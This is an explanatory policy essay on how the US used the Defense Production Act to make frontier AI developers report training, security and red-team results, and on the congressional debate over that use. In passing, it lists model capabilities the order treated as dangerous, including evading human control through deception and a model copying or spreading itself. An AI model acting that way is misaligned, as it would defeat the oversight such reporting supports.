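# Congress and the use of the Defense Production Act to require reports from AI developers, 2023 to 2026

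## What the Defense Production Act allows and how the 2023 AI order used it

The Defense Production Act (DPA) is a 1950 United States law that lets the President direct and finance private industry for national defense. In October 2023, President Joe Biden used it in an executive order that required developers of the most powerful artificial intelligence (AI) models to report to the Department of Commerce on how they trained and protected those models and on the results of their safety tests. President Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but the authority it relied on remained in the law. Some members of Congress had objected to this use of the act, and because most of the act expires unless Congress renews it, they had repeated chances to narrow it. How they used those chances is evidence of how much AI reporting to the executive branch Congress will accept, and on what legal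 basis.

### The three surviving titles

Congress passed the act in September 1950, less than three months after the Korean War began. *The Defense Production Act of 1950*, by Neenan and Nicastro (2023), analysts at the nonpartisan Congressional Research Service, traces the law to the War Powers Acts of 1941 and 1942, which gave the executive branch broad control over industry during the Second World War. The original law had seven titles, which let the President requisition property, ration consumer goods, cap wages and prices, force the settlement of some labor disputes and control credit. Congress let four titles lapse in 1953, leaving Titles I, III and VII. The House Financial Services and Senate Banking committees still write legislation on the act because the 1950 bill covered prices and credit and therefore went to the banking committees of the time.

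Title I lets the President require any company capable of the work to accept a contract that he considers necessary for national defense, and to perform it ahead of its other business (U.S. Code, *Defense Production*, 2022). He may also allocate materials, services and facilities. He may use these powers to control the general distribution of a material in the civilian market only if he finds that the material is scarce, critical and essential to defense, and that there is no less disruptive way to meet the defense need. Mehra's *Executive Orders on AI* (2025), a brief for the Mercatus Center at George Mason University, notes that Trump directed General Motors and General Electric to make ventilators during the COVID-19 pandemic, and that Biden gave makers of baby formula priority for ingredients in 2022.

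Title III lets the President offer loans, loan guarantees, purchases and promises to purchase, and install equipment in private factories, so that industry produces more of something that defense requires. Congress has appropriated at least $13.1 billion for DPA activities since fiscal year 2020, including $10 billion for the pandemic, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026). Before spending under this title, the President generally has to issue a formal determination that certain conditions exist. Trump did so in April 2026 for natural gas processing and storage. In October 2026 his administration turned to DPA funds again to raise the output of fuel refineries, according to CBS News' *Trump to use the Defense Production Act* (2026).

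Title VII, which contains the act's general provisions, lets competing companies make voluntary agreements with antitrust protection, sets up a reserve of industry executives whom the government can call on in an emergency, and provides for the review of foreign takeovers. It also contains the act's expiry date, the power to demand information, and the definition of "national defense" on which every major power in the act depends. In 1950 that definition covered military and atomic energy operations. Congress has since added energy production, emergency preparedness and, after the attacks of September 2001, the protection of critical infrastructure, which may be "physical or cyber-based". Mehra treats the definition as a limit on the President's powers, though it is now a broad one.

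### Section 705, the power to demand information

Biden's order cited the act without naming a section. The Congressional Research Service's *The AI Executive Order and Its Potential Implications for DOD* (2023) concluded that the order "most likely" drew on Title VII, which lets the government compel companies to provide information under section 705. This power has a precedent in the War Powers Act of 1942, which let the President collect the records and reports he needed to enforce that law.

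Section 705 of the Defense Production Act applies to "any person", including companies that are not defense contractors and have taken no government money. It lets the President require reports and record-keeping, inspect books and premises, and take sworn testimony. He may do this "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise", according to the text in the U.S. Code's *Investigations; records; reports; subpoenas; right to counsel*. If someone refuses to obey a subpoena, the government can ask a federal district court to order compliance, and the court can punish further refusal as contempt.

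The President can require information only if it is "necessary or appropriate, in his discretion, to the enforcement or the administration" of the act and the regulations and orders under it. Most of the later legal argument starts with this phrase. It lets the President judge what information is needed, but the need must relate to carrying out the act. In 2003 Congress added a sentence confirming that the power covers industry studies of whether the country's industrial base can support national defense. A department can therefore presumably send questions to a whole industry without having a particular contract or loan in mind.

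The President must issue regulations ensuring that the government uses this power only after two conditions are met. A competent authority must have defined the scope and purpose of the inquiry, and there must be assurance that no federal or other responsible agency already has adequate and authoritative data.

Information that a company hands over is protected if the company requests confidential treatment or the President designates the information confidential. The government may then publish or disclose it only if the President determines that withholding it is contrary to the interest of the national defense. An official who willfully breaks this rule faces the same maximum penalty as a company that willfully refuses to report: a $10,000 fine, a year in prison, or both. Congress raised the maximum fine from $1,000 to $10,000 in 1992. That amount is trivial for a company that can afford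 to train a frontier AI model, so any deterrent effect the section has comes from the prison term and the courts' power to punish contempt.

### Why the power expires

The act has had an expiry date from the beginning, as the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026) notes. Section 717 ends nearly all of Titles I, III and VII on a single date, which Congress has repeatedly moved and which is now 11 December 2026. The U.S. Code's *Termination of chapter* lists the exceptions, which include the provisions on voluntary agreements and on the review of foreign takeovers. Section 705, the legal basis for the AI reporting requirement, is not an exception and expires on the same date.

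The War Powers Acts also had expiry dates of this kind. Such dates suit laws that give the President unusual control over private business in an emergency, because the control ends unless Congress votes to extend it. Without an expiry date, members who wanted to take a power back would have to pass a repeal, probably over the objection of the President who holds it. Congress let four titles of the Defense Production Act expire in 1953 and formally repealed them only in 2009.

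Congress can also amend the act each time it renews it. Neenan and Nicastro count 53 reauthorizations by 2023, many of them short stopgap extensions. Congress has sometimes missed the deadline. The act expired on 20 October 1990, and Congress did not renew it until 17 August 1991, when it backdated the renewal to cover the gap. A lapse may therefore be temporary, but nobody can rely on Congress renewing the act while it lasts.

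It is unclear whether the investigative power in section 705 would survive a lapse of the act. The section grants the power while the act is in effect "and for a period of two years thereafter", yet section 717 terminates section 705 itself. The power may survive for two years so that the government can finish enforcing old orders. That reading would fit with section 706, which preserves lawsuits and prosecutions over violations that took place before the expiry date. Or perhaps nothing survives, because the sentence granting the two years has expired as well. Even if the power does survive, it would be a weak legal basis for a new reporting program, since little of the act would remain to enforce or administer.

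### What the order required

Biden signed Executive Order 14110 (the 2023 AI order) on 30 October 2023. Section 4.2 (Federal Register, 2023) gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to impose the AI reporting requirement. The order's stated aim was to "ensure and verify the continuous availability of safe, reliable, and effective AI", including for national defense and the protection of critical infrastructure. Safety fits less easily than availability in a law about production, and the order did not explain how the two were connected.

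The requirement fell on two groups. The first was companies developing, or showing an intent to develop, "potential dual-use foundation models". A foundation model is a large AI model, trained on broad data, that its users can apply to many different tasks. To count as dual-use under the order, it had to have at least tens of billions of parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts) and had to perform well at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health, or be easy to modify so that it would. The order gave three examples:

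- making it much easier for non-experts to design or acquire chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons;
- enabling powerful cyberattacks by finding and exploiting software flaws automatically;
- evading human control through deception or concealment.

Safeguards did not take a model out of the definition. A developer could not avoid reporting by training its model to refuse dangerous requests.

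These companies had to report to the federal government, on an ongoing basis, about their current and planned training, including its physical and digital security. They had to report who owned and possessed the model weights, meaning the trained parameters, and how the companies protected them; anyone who steals the weights can run the model without its developer. They also had to submit the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to make a system fail or misbehave, and describe what they had done to meet their safety objectives.

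The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, was to write guidance for those tests. Until it did, companies had to report the results of any tests they had run for four dangers: help with biological weapons, the discovery and exploitation of software vulnerabilities, the use of software to influence real or virtual events, and the model's ability to copy or spread itself. The interim rule did not require companies to run such tests.

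The second group was companies, individuals and other organizations that acquired, developed or possessed a potential large-scale computing cluster. They had to report that the cluster existed, where it was and how much computing power it had, regardless of what they used it for.

"Potential dual-use foundation model" is a description of capabilities, and a developer cannot be sure of a model's capabilities before training it. The order dealt with this by using computing power as a stand-in. The Secretary of Commerce was to define the technical thresholds and update them regularly, in consultation with the Secretaries of State, Defense and Energy and the Director of National Intelligence. Until then, these applied:

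| Subject of the report | Interim threshold |
|---|---|
| Any AI model | More than 10^26 operations in training |
| A model trained mainly on biological sequence data | More than 10^23 operations in training |
| A computing cluster | A theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second for AI training, in one datacenter, with network links of over 100 gigabits per second |

An operation here is a single calculation, such as adding or multiplying two numbers, and 10^26 is a one followed by 26 zeros. The threshold for biological models was a thousand times lower, so much smaller systems could meet it.

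The reporting requirement did not make companies wait for approval, reach a minimum score on a test or stop a training run. Section 4.2 also contained instructions about foreign customers who rent American cloud computing to train large models. Those instructions relied on a different law, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, and would have stayed in effect after the DPA's expiry.

### How the two thresholds fit together

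The training threshold counts a total and the cluster threshold measures a speed, so dividing one by the other gives a time. A cluster exactly at the threshold, running at its theoretical peak, performs 10^20 operations each second. To reach 10^26 it needs

10^26 ÷ 10^20 = 10^6 seconds,

that is, a million seconds. A day has 86,400 seconds, so the run takes about 11.6 days.

No real cluster runs at its peak speed for that long, because chips wait for data from memory or other chips, and machines fail and have to restart. If the cluster averages a share *u* of its peak speed, the time becomes 10^6 ÷ *u* seconds. The rates below are assumptions for illustration.

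| Assumed utilization | Time to reach 10^26 operations |
|---|---|
| 100% (theoretical peak) | 11.6 days |
| 50% | 23.1 days |
| 40% | 28.9 days |
| 30% | 38.6 days |

Running at 40% of its peak speed, the smallest reportable cluster could train a reportable model in about a month. A reportable biological model would take about 42 minutes at that speed, or about 17 minutes at peak.

The order needed both thresholds because each covered cases the other missed. A cluster with a tenth of the threshold speed was exempt from the cluster report, but at 40% utilization it could still pass 10^26 operations in about 289 days, and its user would then have a model to report. The cluster definition also covered only machines in a single datacenter, so a company that split a training run between two sites, each just under the limit, would have had no cluster to report. It would still have had to count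 the operations at both sites toward the training total. Through the cluster reports, the government could also learn about capacity that nobody had yet used for a large model.

### From the order to its revocation

The 90 days ended on 28 January 2024. A day later, Boak (2024) reported in *AI companies to start safety test reports under Defense Production Act* that the administration was about to start implementing the requirement. Companies had committed to a set of categories for their safety tests, but there was no common standard yet, so the government could not easily compare one developer's results with another's. Ben Buchanan, the White House special adviser on AI, told Boak that the government wanted to know that AI systems were safe before their release, and that companies "need to meet that bar". Buchanan was describing an expectation, since section 4.2 set no safety standard for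 release and only required companies to disclose information.

On 11 September 2024 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which handles export controls and surveys the defense industry, published a proposal to make the requirement a standing regulation. *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024) would have required companies to report every quarter and answer the bureau's follow-up questions, according to the law firm Steptoe's *BIS Proposes New Reporting Requirements for Advanced AI Models and Computing Clusters*. The bureau expected the rule to affect only a small number of "well-resourced technology companies", a phrase quoted in Hinckley Allen's *Executive Branch Continues to Take Steps to Regulate AI*.

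The proposal is also the clearest sign of which part of section 705 the department meant to rely on. According to a legal briefing on Mondaq, the new rule would have joined the bureau's existing regulations on industrial base surveys. Congress had written such studies into section 705 in 2003. In legal terms, the department was treating AI reports as a recurring survey of an industry that matters to defense, which is a more modest description than a safety regime for AI.

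The Bureau of Industry and Security accepted comments on the proposal until 11 October 2024. There is no known final rule. Trump rescinded the 2023 AI order through Executive Order 14148 on 20 January 2025, the day he returned to office, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. This removed the instruction on which the proposal was based but left section 705 in place, so a later President could try to use the section in the same way as long as Congress keeps it in force.

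The legality of the requirement was disputed throughout. Critics such as Mehra argued that it went beyond the purposes for which section 705 allows the President to collect information. No court is known to have ruled on the question.

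## The case against using the act to oversee AI

Objections to the AI reporting requirement were mild at first. On 6 December 2023, five weeks after Biden signed the 2023 AI order, Rep. Nancy Mace, the South Carolina Republican who chaired the House Oversight subcommittee on cybersecurity and government technology, held a hearing on the order. She noted that the President had invoked "extraordinary emergency powers" (House Oversight Committee, *White House Policy on AI*, 2024, hearing transcript). But her opening statement did not dispute his authority, and she stressed that most of the order dealt with high-risk uses of AI rather than the technology itself. Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, whom the Republican majority had invited to testify, described what the order required of large computing providers as "basic disclosures". All five witnesses agreed that the order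 was a good start.

The chair of the House Energy and Commerce Committee attacked the reporting requirement at a hearing on 13 December 2023. Twenty state attorneys general wrote to the Commerce Department on 2 February 2024 that the act gave the President no power to impose it. Mace opened her second hearing, "White House Overreach on AI", on 21 March 2024 by calling this use of the DPA "quite frankly, illegal".

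Opponents made six main arguments. Four were about the President's authority under the act. Opponents said that the act is about production, that there was no emergency, that the same reasoning would apply to any new technology, and that the President had bypassed Congress. Congress could remove these four objections by enacting a reporting requirement itself. Opponents also said that reporting would turn into a system of permission and that the Commerce Department could not protect the data. These two objections would apply equally to a requirement that Congress enacted.

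### The hearing of 21 March 2024

Mace heard four witnesses. The majority invited Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, Jennifer Huddleston of the Cato Institute and Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, all from organizations that favor light regulation of new technology. The Democrats invited Nicol Turner Lee of the Brookings Institution. Nobody from the administration testified, so Turner Lee and the Democratic members had to defend the order.

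Mace told the witnesses that she was a big fan of yes-or-no answers. These are the questions she put to the whole panel in that spirit, with the replies in the official transcript, the House Oversight Committee's *White House Overreach on AI* (2024):

| Mace's question | Thierer | Huddleston | Chilson | Turner Lee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can we trust the Commerce Department to keep this data from China or another adversary? | No | Called for more discussion of cybersecurity, in government and beyond | No, "and we should not have to" | Yes |
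| Should we trust the government as the ultimate arbiter of disinformation? | No | No | No | Yes, alongside civil society and industry |
| Should developers have to hand over all test results and data, even on politics or religion? | No | "Highly concerning" | No | Yes, especially where the stakes are high |
| Could the same justification reach any emerging technology? | Yes | Yes | The order has "no limiting principle" | The President used the act because Congress had not acted |

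The three-to-one split is weak evidence of what experts in general thought, because the majority had picked three of the four witnesses. Connolly, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, pointed out that the majority's witnesses had praised the order in December.

Some of the questions also misstated the requirement. Mace said that companies had to share their secrets "on a daily basis", but the order required "ongoing" reports, and the Commerce Department later proposed quarterly ones. Her question about politics and religion had little to do with the interim rule, which covered four specific dangers. However, NIST could have asked for more in its later guidance, and the objectors did not trust the administration to limit its requests.

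Willful refusal to report can bring a prison term. Rep. William Timmons, a South Carolina Republican, asked whether the chief executive or the board would go to jail if a company refused. Turner Lee said that enforcement needed more clarification, and Thierer had no answer either.

Late in the hearing, Mace asked whether the department had done anything yet under the DPA provisions. Chilson said he had heard of a request to some companies in mid-December 2023. This puzzled him because he understood that no existing model had reached the reporting threshold. He guessed that the department was relying on the clause about companies that showed an intent to develop such a model.

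Much of the testimony concerned other parts of the order. Chilson complained that its definition of AI was broad enough to cover everyday software, including common financial tools. That may be a fair criticism of the order as a whole, but the reporting requirement applied only above fixed computing thresholds.

### The act is about production

In her opening statement, Mace asked, "What does this have to do with defense production?" Thierer told her that the order "flips the Defense Production Act on its head" by turning a law that encourages production into a way to limit some of it. Rep. Tim Burchett, a Tennessee Republican, asked what materials or goods the order directed companies to produce. Chilson answered "documents," which he described as full of sensitive commercial and cybersecurity information.

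Chilson, a former chief technologist of the Federal Trade Commission, also gave the fullest legal version of the argument. In *Government Overreach in the Presidential Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence*, Chilson (2024) argued that the act could not support section 4.2 because it exists to spur defense production, is no substitute for lawmaking by Congress, and is an emergency power that was used when there was no emergency.

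On production, he accepted that section 705 was the most likely legal basis. But he wrote that the government mostly uses that section to assess the industrial base, so that it can decide where to spend Title III money on expanding production. Section 4.2 had no such purpose, and if anything it would discourage production by putting new duties on anyone who built a model above a certain size. He added at the hearing that there was no shortage to fix, that the United States led the world in AI, and that the White House seemed more worried about too much AI than too little.

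The state attorneys general, led by Sean Reyes of Utah, had made the same point in a February letter to Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo. They argued that the act lets the President order the production of materials for military defense but not supervise the development of a new technology, according to a release by the Utah Attorney General. The signers were all Republicans, as State AG Report's *Republican AGs Express Concern over Potential for Political Bias* notes, and they were answering a NIST request for information about its work under the order.

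The administration gave two rather different replies. In one, Saif Khan, an adviser to Raimondo, described the requirement to the House Energy and Commerce Committee as a survey. The Bureau of Industry and Security would send AI developers "ongoing surveys" asking how they built advanced models and what they did to keep them safe and secure (Khan, 2023, *Statement of Saif Khan*). This is the better legal answer because section 705 expressly covers industry studies.

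At a budget hearing in June 2024, Rep. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, asked Raimondo why a law for securing munitions in wartime should apply to companies with no part in the defense supply chain. "It's not tanks and missiles," she said, but in the modern world AI, semiconductors, data centers, satellites and drones are "all technology". The exchange appears in the Americans for Prosperity Foundation's *Rep. Obernolte Questions Secretary Raimondo on Abuse of the DPA* (2024). The foundation, which opposed the reporting requirement, replied that it did nothing to increase AI production and that there was no shortfall to remedy. Raimondo's answer gave a reason to think that AI matters for defense but did not explain how the reports would help anyone produce AI.

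The production argument is right about Titles I and III, but it is weaker against section 705, which is only a power to collect information. Burchett asked whether any President had used the act to extract information from companies instead of encouraging production, and neither Thierer nor Chilson could think of an earlier case. Yet the industrial base assessments in Chilson's written testimony are earlier cases. I think the objectors' best legal argument is the narrower one that section 705 covers only information the government needs to carry out the act. It is hard to name a decision under the act that would depend on whether a language model had passed its safety tests.

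### No emergency, or none that would end

Mace also said the country was not at war. She argued that any AI emergency would not be temporary, because AI is not going away, so the new powers had "no logical sunset".

Chilson argued that there was no emergency. AI was advancing quickly, but as part of a long trend. He traced neural network algorithms back to at least the 1970s, and Google researchers had published the transformer, the design behind ChatGPT, in 2017. American companies were already ahead. Congress regularly legislates on most of the harms that the order listed, such as fraud, bias and the displacement of workers. The order also mentioned risks to national security, but the act deals specifically with the risk that American industry will be unable to supply what defense and disaster recovery require, and Chilson found no mention of that risk in the order. Because the duties were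 "ongoing", he inferred that the administration saw no end to the supposed emergency.

Connolly came closest to replying on 21 March when he called AI an "urgent and imminent subject", but he did not say what the emergency was.

He may not have needed to. The act's declaration of policy covers defense requirements in peacetime as well as in a national emergency, and section 705 does not make an emergency a condition for collecting information. The same provisions weaken Obernolte's description of the act as a wartime law. Mace's remark about the sunset is harder to dismiss. Although the DPA's expiry date formally gave the power a sunset, Congress renews the act for its other uses. A President could keep collecting AI reports for as long as it did so, whether or not members had ever decided that they wanted them.

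### The same reasoning would reach any new technology

The national security argument for making AI developers report would seem to apply to makers of other important technologies too. Mace asked the panel whether a President could use the same justification to demand sensitive plans and data from firms in any emerging field. Thierer said yes, and that this was a reason to avoid it. Chilson expected people to "continue to walk down this road". In his written testimony, he had predicted that the requirement would produce little except filings and "a legal precedent for unilateral Presidential regulation of the economy".

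Turner Lee replied that the President had turned to the act when Congress had not acted, and that if Congress set some parameters, "I do not think we would have that problem". Her reply comes close to conceding the objection, since it relies on a new law to set the limit.

Raimondo's answer to Obernolte three months later must have confirmed the objectors' fears, because she defended using the act for AI by listing other technologies to which the same reasoning would apply.

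The conditions in section 705 set some limits, but the act defines "national defense" so broadly that few important technologies fall wholly outside it. The objectors were probably right that the reasoning extends well beyond AI. However, it supports only a power to demand reports, which is much narrower than a power to regulate the economy.

### Congress was already debating AI

The objectors also thought the order breached the separation of powers. In *Statement of Jennifer Huddleston* (2024), Huddleston argued that Biden could not justify it by saying Congress had neglected AI, because members had introduced numerous bills on the subject and almost every committee seemed to have held a hearing. She thought even people who liked the policy should worry, because presidents rarely give such authority back and the next one to use it might have quite different views.

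Chilson told the subcommittee that Congress was considering 28 AI bills, though his written testimony cites a tracker that lists 78. He argued that the President could not "skip ahead of Congress". Rep. Eric Burlison, a Missouri Republican, called the order an authoritarian move by people who had never run for office.

Sen. Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, told reporters in early December 2023 that some in his party had concerns about the use of the act, and that people should look at what Congress had designed it for. He did not question Biden's intentions. "We'd like to do this with legislation," he said, according to Axios.

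Connolly replied that none of the bills had become law and none was likely to. Timmons answered that slowness in Congress "does not give the President the right to legislate for us", though he admitted that Congress did need to act.

The argument from pending bills depends on the argument about production. If section 705 covers the AI reports, Congress gave the President this power long ago, and pending bills do not take it away; otherwise, the President lacked the power whether or not anyone had introduced a bill on AI. The number of bills therefore does not affect whether the requirement was legal, but it is relevant to whether the President should have waited, out of prudence and respect for Congress.

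This is also the objection that a statute would answer most completely. Huddleston acknowledged that Congress might adopt a similar regime itself, though she warned that this could harm innovation. Rounds apparently wanted some kind of law, while Senators Ted Cruz and John Thune planned to change the DPA. The objectors disagreed about what a law should contain. Thierer wanted Congress to override state and local AI laws. When Burlison suggested leaving the subject to the states as a set of experiments, Thierer warned him about a patchwork of conflicting rules.

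### Reporting would turn into permission

The House Energy and Commerce Committee questioned Khan and officials from two other departments at its hearing on 13 December 2023. The staff memo, *Energy and Commerce Full Committee Hearing on Artificial Intelligence* (2023), described the subject as how to balance the risks of AI against the need to keep the United States ahead of competitors such as China. The chair, Cathy McMorris Rodgers, a Washington Republican, said that the DPA provision had a very broad scope and "moves us into a permission based approval process". She also considered Biden inconsistent because he had not used the act to streamline environmental permits for semiconductor production. That complaint is hard to reconcile with the argument that presidents should keep to the act's original purpose.

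Khan disagreed with her. He said the Commerce Department saw the reporting requirement as "really just an information gathering exercise", not an approval process. The government, he said, needed to understand what the most advanced models could do because some of those capabilities might raise national security concerns.

Khan was right about the text of the order, since section 4.2 did not make companies wait for approval. Huddleston's written statement described developers as having to submit to government-run red-teaming, but the order required them to report test results, not to let the government run the tests.

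Huddleston's version of the argument does not depend on a formal veto. She told Mace's subcommittee that even where the order was vague, it signaled to developers that they should seek permission first, and that investors might start to wonder whether the government would let a technology develop fully. Turner Lee, by contrast, thought clear baselines would give companies more certainty and help them innovate. Neither offered evidence about how companies had responded, and hardly any existed in March 2024.

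To the attorneys general, the reporting requirements seemed to be "merely a pretext" for finding out who was building AI models and pressuring those developers to do what the administration wanted, according to passages of their letter in Fox News. They thought officials might use the fight against "disinformation" as a reason to censor what models produced. They also called the process a "governmental black box" because the administration had not disclosed how it would use the information. Thierer called such pressure jawboning, the usual term for officials pressuring a company without a legal order.

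Khan's answer does not meet this objection, since officials can put pressure on a company without a power of approval. Knowing what the company is doing may be enough. The order set no bar for release, yet Ben Buchanan said companies "need to meet that bar" first, which suggests that the worry had some basis. Turner Lee replied that the panel was confusing government surveillance with accountability for high-stakes uses of AI. The Commerce Department did not respond to Fox News' request for comment, and seven weeks after the letter Thierer said he had seen no answers to its questions.

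Chilson raised a more practical objection, telling Timmons that a company might keep its models below the threshold to avoid reporting, or move abroad, where some governments were already courting AI firms with promises of lighter rules. He named no company that had done either. A developer able to pay for 10^26 operations of training seems unlikely to settle for a weaker model to avoid a quarterly report. Heavier duties or a much lower threshold might make avoidance more likely.

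All of this would apply to a statute as much as to an executive order. Congress could forbid officials to use the reports for other purposes, but they would still know what they had read. Some opponents of licensing still wanted mandatory reporting. Daniel Ho, a Stanford law professor whom the majority had invited to the first hearing, told the subcommittee that licensing foundation models would concentrate power in a few companies. In the same testimony, he asked for a mandatory system for reporting harms from AI, like those for medical devices and cybersecurity.

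The fear that AI developers would need the government's permission outlasted Biden's order. In June 2026 Trump signed an order that seeks government access to major new models before their release. Its provisions for the industry are voluntary, and it rules out any reading that creates a mandatory "licensing, pre-clearance, or permitting requirement", according to *AI Security Order Acknowledges Risks, But Stops Short of Regulating Industry*. Trump had nearly issued a version with a 90-day review window in May, but withdrew it over concerns that the wait would hurt American laboratories competing with China. The signed order allows 30 days, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Assessing Trump’s Executive Order on AI Oversight*.

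### The Commerce Department could not protect the data

Hackers broke into Raimondo's email account in 2023, in an attack that also compromised other department staff's emails (The Washington Times, 2024). Mace asked how the same department could look after "the crown jewel secrets" of the most powerful AI systems. Turner Lee answered "Yes", the department could be trusted, but gave no reasons.

Mace took the rest of this argument from John Villasenor, a colleague of Turner Lee's at Brookings, who had published it there three weeks after Biden signed the order. In *How the White House’s AI Executive Order could increase U.S. cyber vulnerabilities* (2023), Villasenor warned of both espionage and sabotage. Companies had to describe how they protected their model weights, and a thief who obtained those descriptions could use them to get past the protections. He compared this to a jewelry store,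 which is safer if burglars have to guess at its security measures. He also warned that a government database of large computing clusters, with their locations and computing power, would give an enemy a "target list" for a cyberattack on American computing.

He doubted that the government would guard such valuable information well, and he cited earlier breaches. In the mid-2010s, a foreign state reportedly stole information on tens of millions of people from the federal Office of Personnel Management. Two weeks before he wrote, the state of Maine disclosed a breach that exposed the data of about 1.3 million people, nearly as many as live there.

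The confidentiality rule in section 705 restrains officials but does not stop a foreign intelligence service from stealing the reports. The theft of descriptions of how a company guards its weights would do more harm than the theft of data center locations. Those descriptions are not public, whereas very large data centers are hard to hide, so an enemy could probably compile much of a target list without breaking into anything.

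Villasenor also thought the duty was hard to comply with. A company that makes five test runs before the final training run might not know whether to count the operations in all six or only in the last. The number of operations needed to multiply two numbers can also vary widely with the precision, and the users of a modern chip may not know how many it has performed. A law with the same threshold would raise the same questions.

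Governments hold dangerous databases when they have to. Villasenor accepted that the tax authorities need tax records, but he saw "no inherent need" for detailed government files on private AI models and computing clusters. The main disagreement is therefore over Khan's claim that the government had to understand the most advanced models, and Congress would not settle it by writing the reporting duty into law. Villasenor advised the department to assume that foreign states would steal whatever it collected, and to ask only for highly generalized information. A stolen report would then do less damage, but officials would also learn less about whether a company's weights were safe.

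## The case for the order, and for writing reporting duties into law

At Mace's hearing in March 2024, Democrats defended the 2023 AI order mainly by criticizing Congress. Connolly, a Virginia Democrat, told Chilson he was puzzled to hear so much about the order's length. Chilson replied that the length bothered him because it made the order look like legislation without a bill number. Connolly interrupted him and turned to Chilson's more serious charge, that the order usurped the role of Congress.

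### The argument from inaction

Connolly said the President had an obligation to deal with AI and had done "what Congress ought to do but is not going to do", according to the House Oversight Committee transcript. When one branch of government fails to act, he said, it creates "a vacuum that almost demands the others act", depending on how urgent the subject is. "This is not a serious Congress," he said. By his count, about a hundred bills had become law in the first session of the previous Congress, compared with 31 in the current one, half of which named post offices. The AI bills had stalled as well.

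Connolly called himself a champion of the rights of the legislature and thought James Madison had meant Congress to be the leading branch. He was defending the executive only "in this particular case", and he seemed annoyed at having to. That week the House was about to vote on a spending bill that gave no money to a federal technology fund he had helped a Republican colleague create.

Rep. Ayanna Pressley, a Massachusetts Democrat, also argued that the slowness of Congress had forced the administration to act, and she called the charge of overreach "absurd". *Conservatives prepare attack on Biden's AI order* (Chatterjee and Bordelon, 2024), published in Politico, quoted Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, who compared the choice to sitting in a sinking boat or finding some way to make it move. Raimondo apparently made a similar argument to Obernolte that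 June. The Americans for Prosperity Foundation, a critic of the order, wrote that she had hinted that her department was using the DPA because Congress had given it no new tools.

This explains why a President would want to act, but it does not show that he had the power to. The meaning of Section 705 does not depend on how many laws Congress passes in a year. Connolly never mentioned Section 705, although it would have supported his case better than the number of post offices.

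His argument resembles one that Justice Robert Jackson made in a Korean War case. In April 1952 President Harry Truman ordered his Commerce Secretary to seize the country's steel mills to prevent a strike, and the Supreme Court ruled against him in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*. Jackson, who agreed with the result, wrote that inertia or indifference in Congress may sometimes invite a President to act on his own responsibility, at least in practice. But Jackson was writing about powers that a President claims under the Constitution, whereas the AI reporting requirement relied on a statute. Truman also had statutes available, including the Defense Production Act, which then still let the President requisition property. The government admitted that it had not met the conditions in those laws, and the urgency of the strike did not excuse it.

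Courts became less likely to accept the administration's reading of the law after June 2024, when the Supreme Court stopped judges from deferring to agencies' readings of ambiguous laws. Divyansh Kaushik of the Federation of American Scientists had told Politico that January that the order could suffer from such a ruling. A judge hearing a challenge to the reporting requirement would now have had to decide independently what section 705 covers, though the words "in his discretion" would still have helped the government.

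### The national security justification

Ben Buchanan, the White House adviser on AI, said at an Aspen Institute event that Biden had used the act "because there is — no kidding — a national security concern". The White House declined to tell Chatterjee and Bordelon why it had picked this law. A Commerce Department spokesperson told them that the requirement was a way to gather information about current practices "for a limited set of advanced models".

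The interim threshold was high, so the limit was real. Many people, including some Republicans, shared Buchanan's concern. But section 705 is not a general power to investigate threats to the country, so the administration still had to explain how the reports would help it carry out the Defense Production Act.

The Commerce Department gave its fullest explanation in a proposed rule published in the Federal Register (2024), more than ten months after the order. It began with how companies already used AI in defense production. Makers of aircraft, tanks and missile launchers used AI models to make their equipment more accurate and easier to maneuver. Makers of satellites and radar used them to separate signals from noise, and cybersecurity firms used them to respond to attacks faster. The department said that large foundation models could improve all these products further, and that other countries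 were trying to build them into their own defenses. American defense suppliers would need to do the same to stay competitive, and the act treats industry's international competitiveness as part of its ability to support national defense.

From there the department derived a use for each kind of report:

- The number of companies building large models, and the kinds of model they were building, would help the government decide whether to stimulate development.
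- Safety tests would show which models were reliable enough for military products, where an error could cost lives.
- Descriptions of security measures would show which models an enemy could disable or manipulate.
- Evidence of dangerous capabilities, such as help with biological weapons, would help the government judge whether to invest in defenses against foreign adversaries and terrorists who used such models.

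This is a much stronger case than Raimondo or Buchanan made in public. It answers the objection that no decision under the act could depend on whether a language model had passed its safety tests. A government deciding whether to spend Title III money on more reliable models would have good reason to look at test results for existing ones. The last item on the list is the weakest, because almost any danger could justify some future investment in defense. If the government only wanted to know whether a model was fit for a weapon, it could have made test results a condition of buying it. The department needed section 705 because it also wanted to know about models that nobody had offered to sell it.

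By then it had already used the power. On 26 January 2024, two days before the order's deadline, it sent a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing or planning to develop such models. The published case came nearly eight months later.

Chatterjee and Bordelon found that Democrats in Congress largely defended Biden's treatment of AI as an emergency, but conceded that using the DPA to justify reporting could get messy. One anonymous Democratic staffer on the Senate Commerce Committee told them it was "nice to have the power", but that the government should not use it "in a heavy-handed fashion". The staffer seems to have been worried about how the administration would use the act rather than whether it could.

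Turner Lee conceded more. Pressley had asked her about biased algorithms and other harms to marginalized groups, and she later told Burchett that dealing with these required transparency and disclosure, but not the DPA. She thought Biden had invoked the act to give the country a push so that it would not fall behind China, but section 705 does not list giving such a push among the purposes for which the President may demand information.

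### Reporting, but by statute

Turner Lee also urged Congress to legislate on what was already in the order, and warned that if it did not, the states, China and other countries would set the rules. She recommended two bills, one to create a national commission on AI and one to address deceptive AI content in elections, but neither would have required reports on large training runs.

Rounds, who told Politico in January 2024 that there was no national emergency on AI, was on the other side of the debate but reached a similar position. If his earlier call for legislation meant that the government should learn about the most powerful models, but only under a law written for that purpose, he had a good case. Such a law would not have to depend on a link between safety tests and production. Congress could choose the agency, limit how officials used the reports, and set a penalty large enough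 to deter a rich company. The duty would also outlast the President who signed the law, whereas Trump could end the AI reporting requirement on his own.

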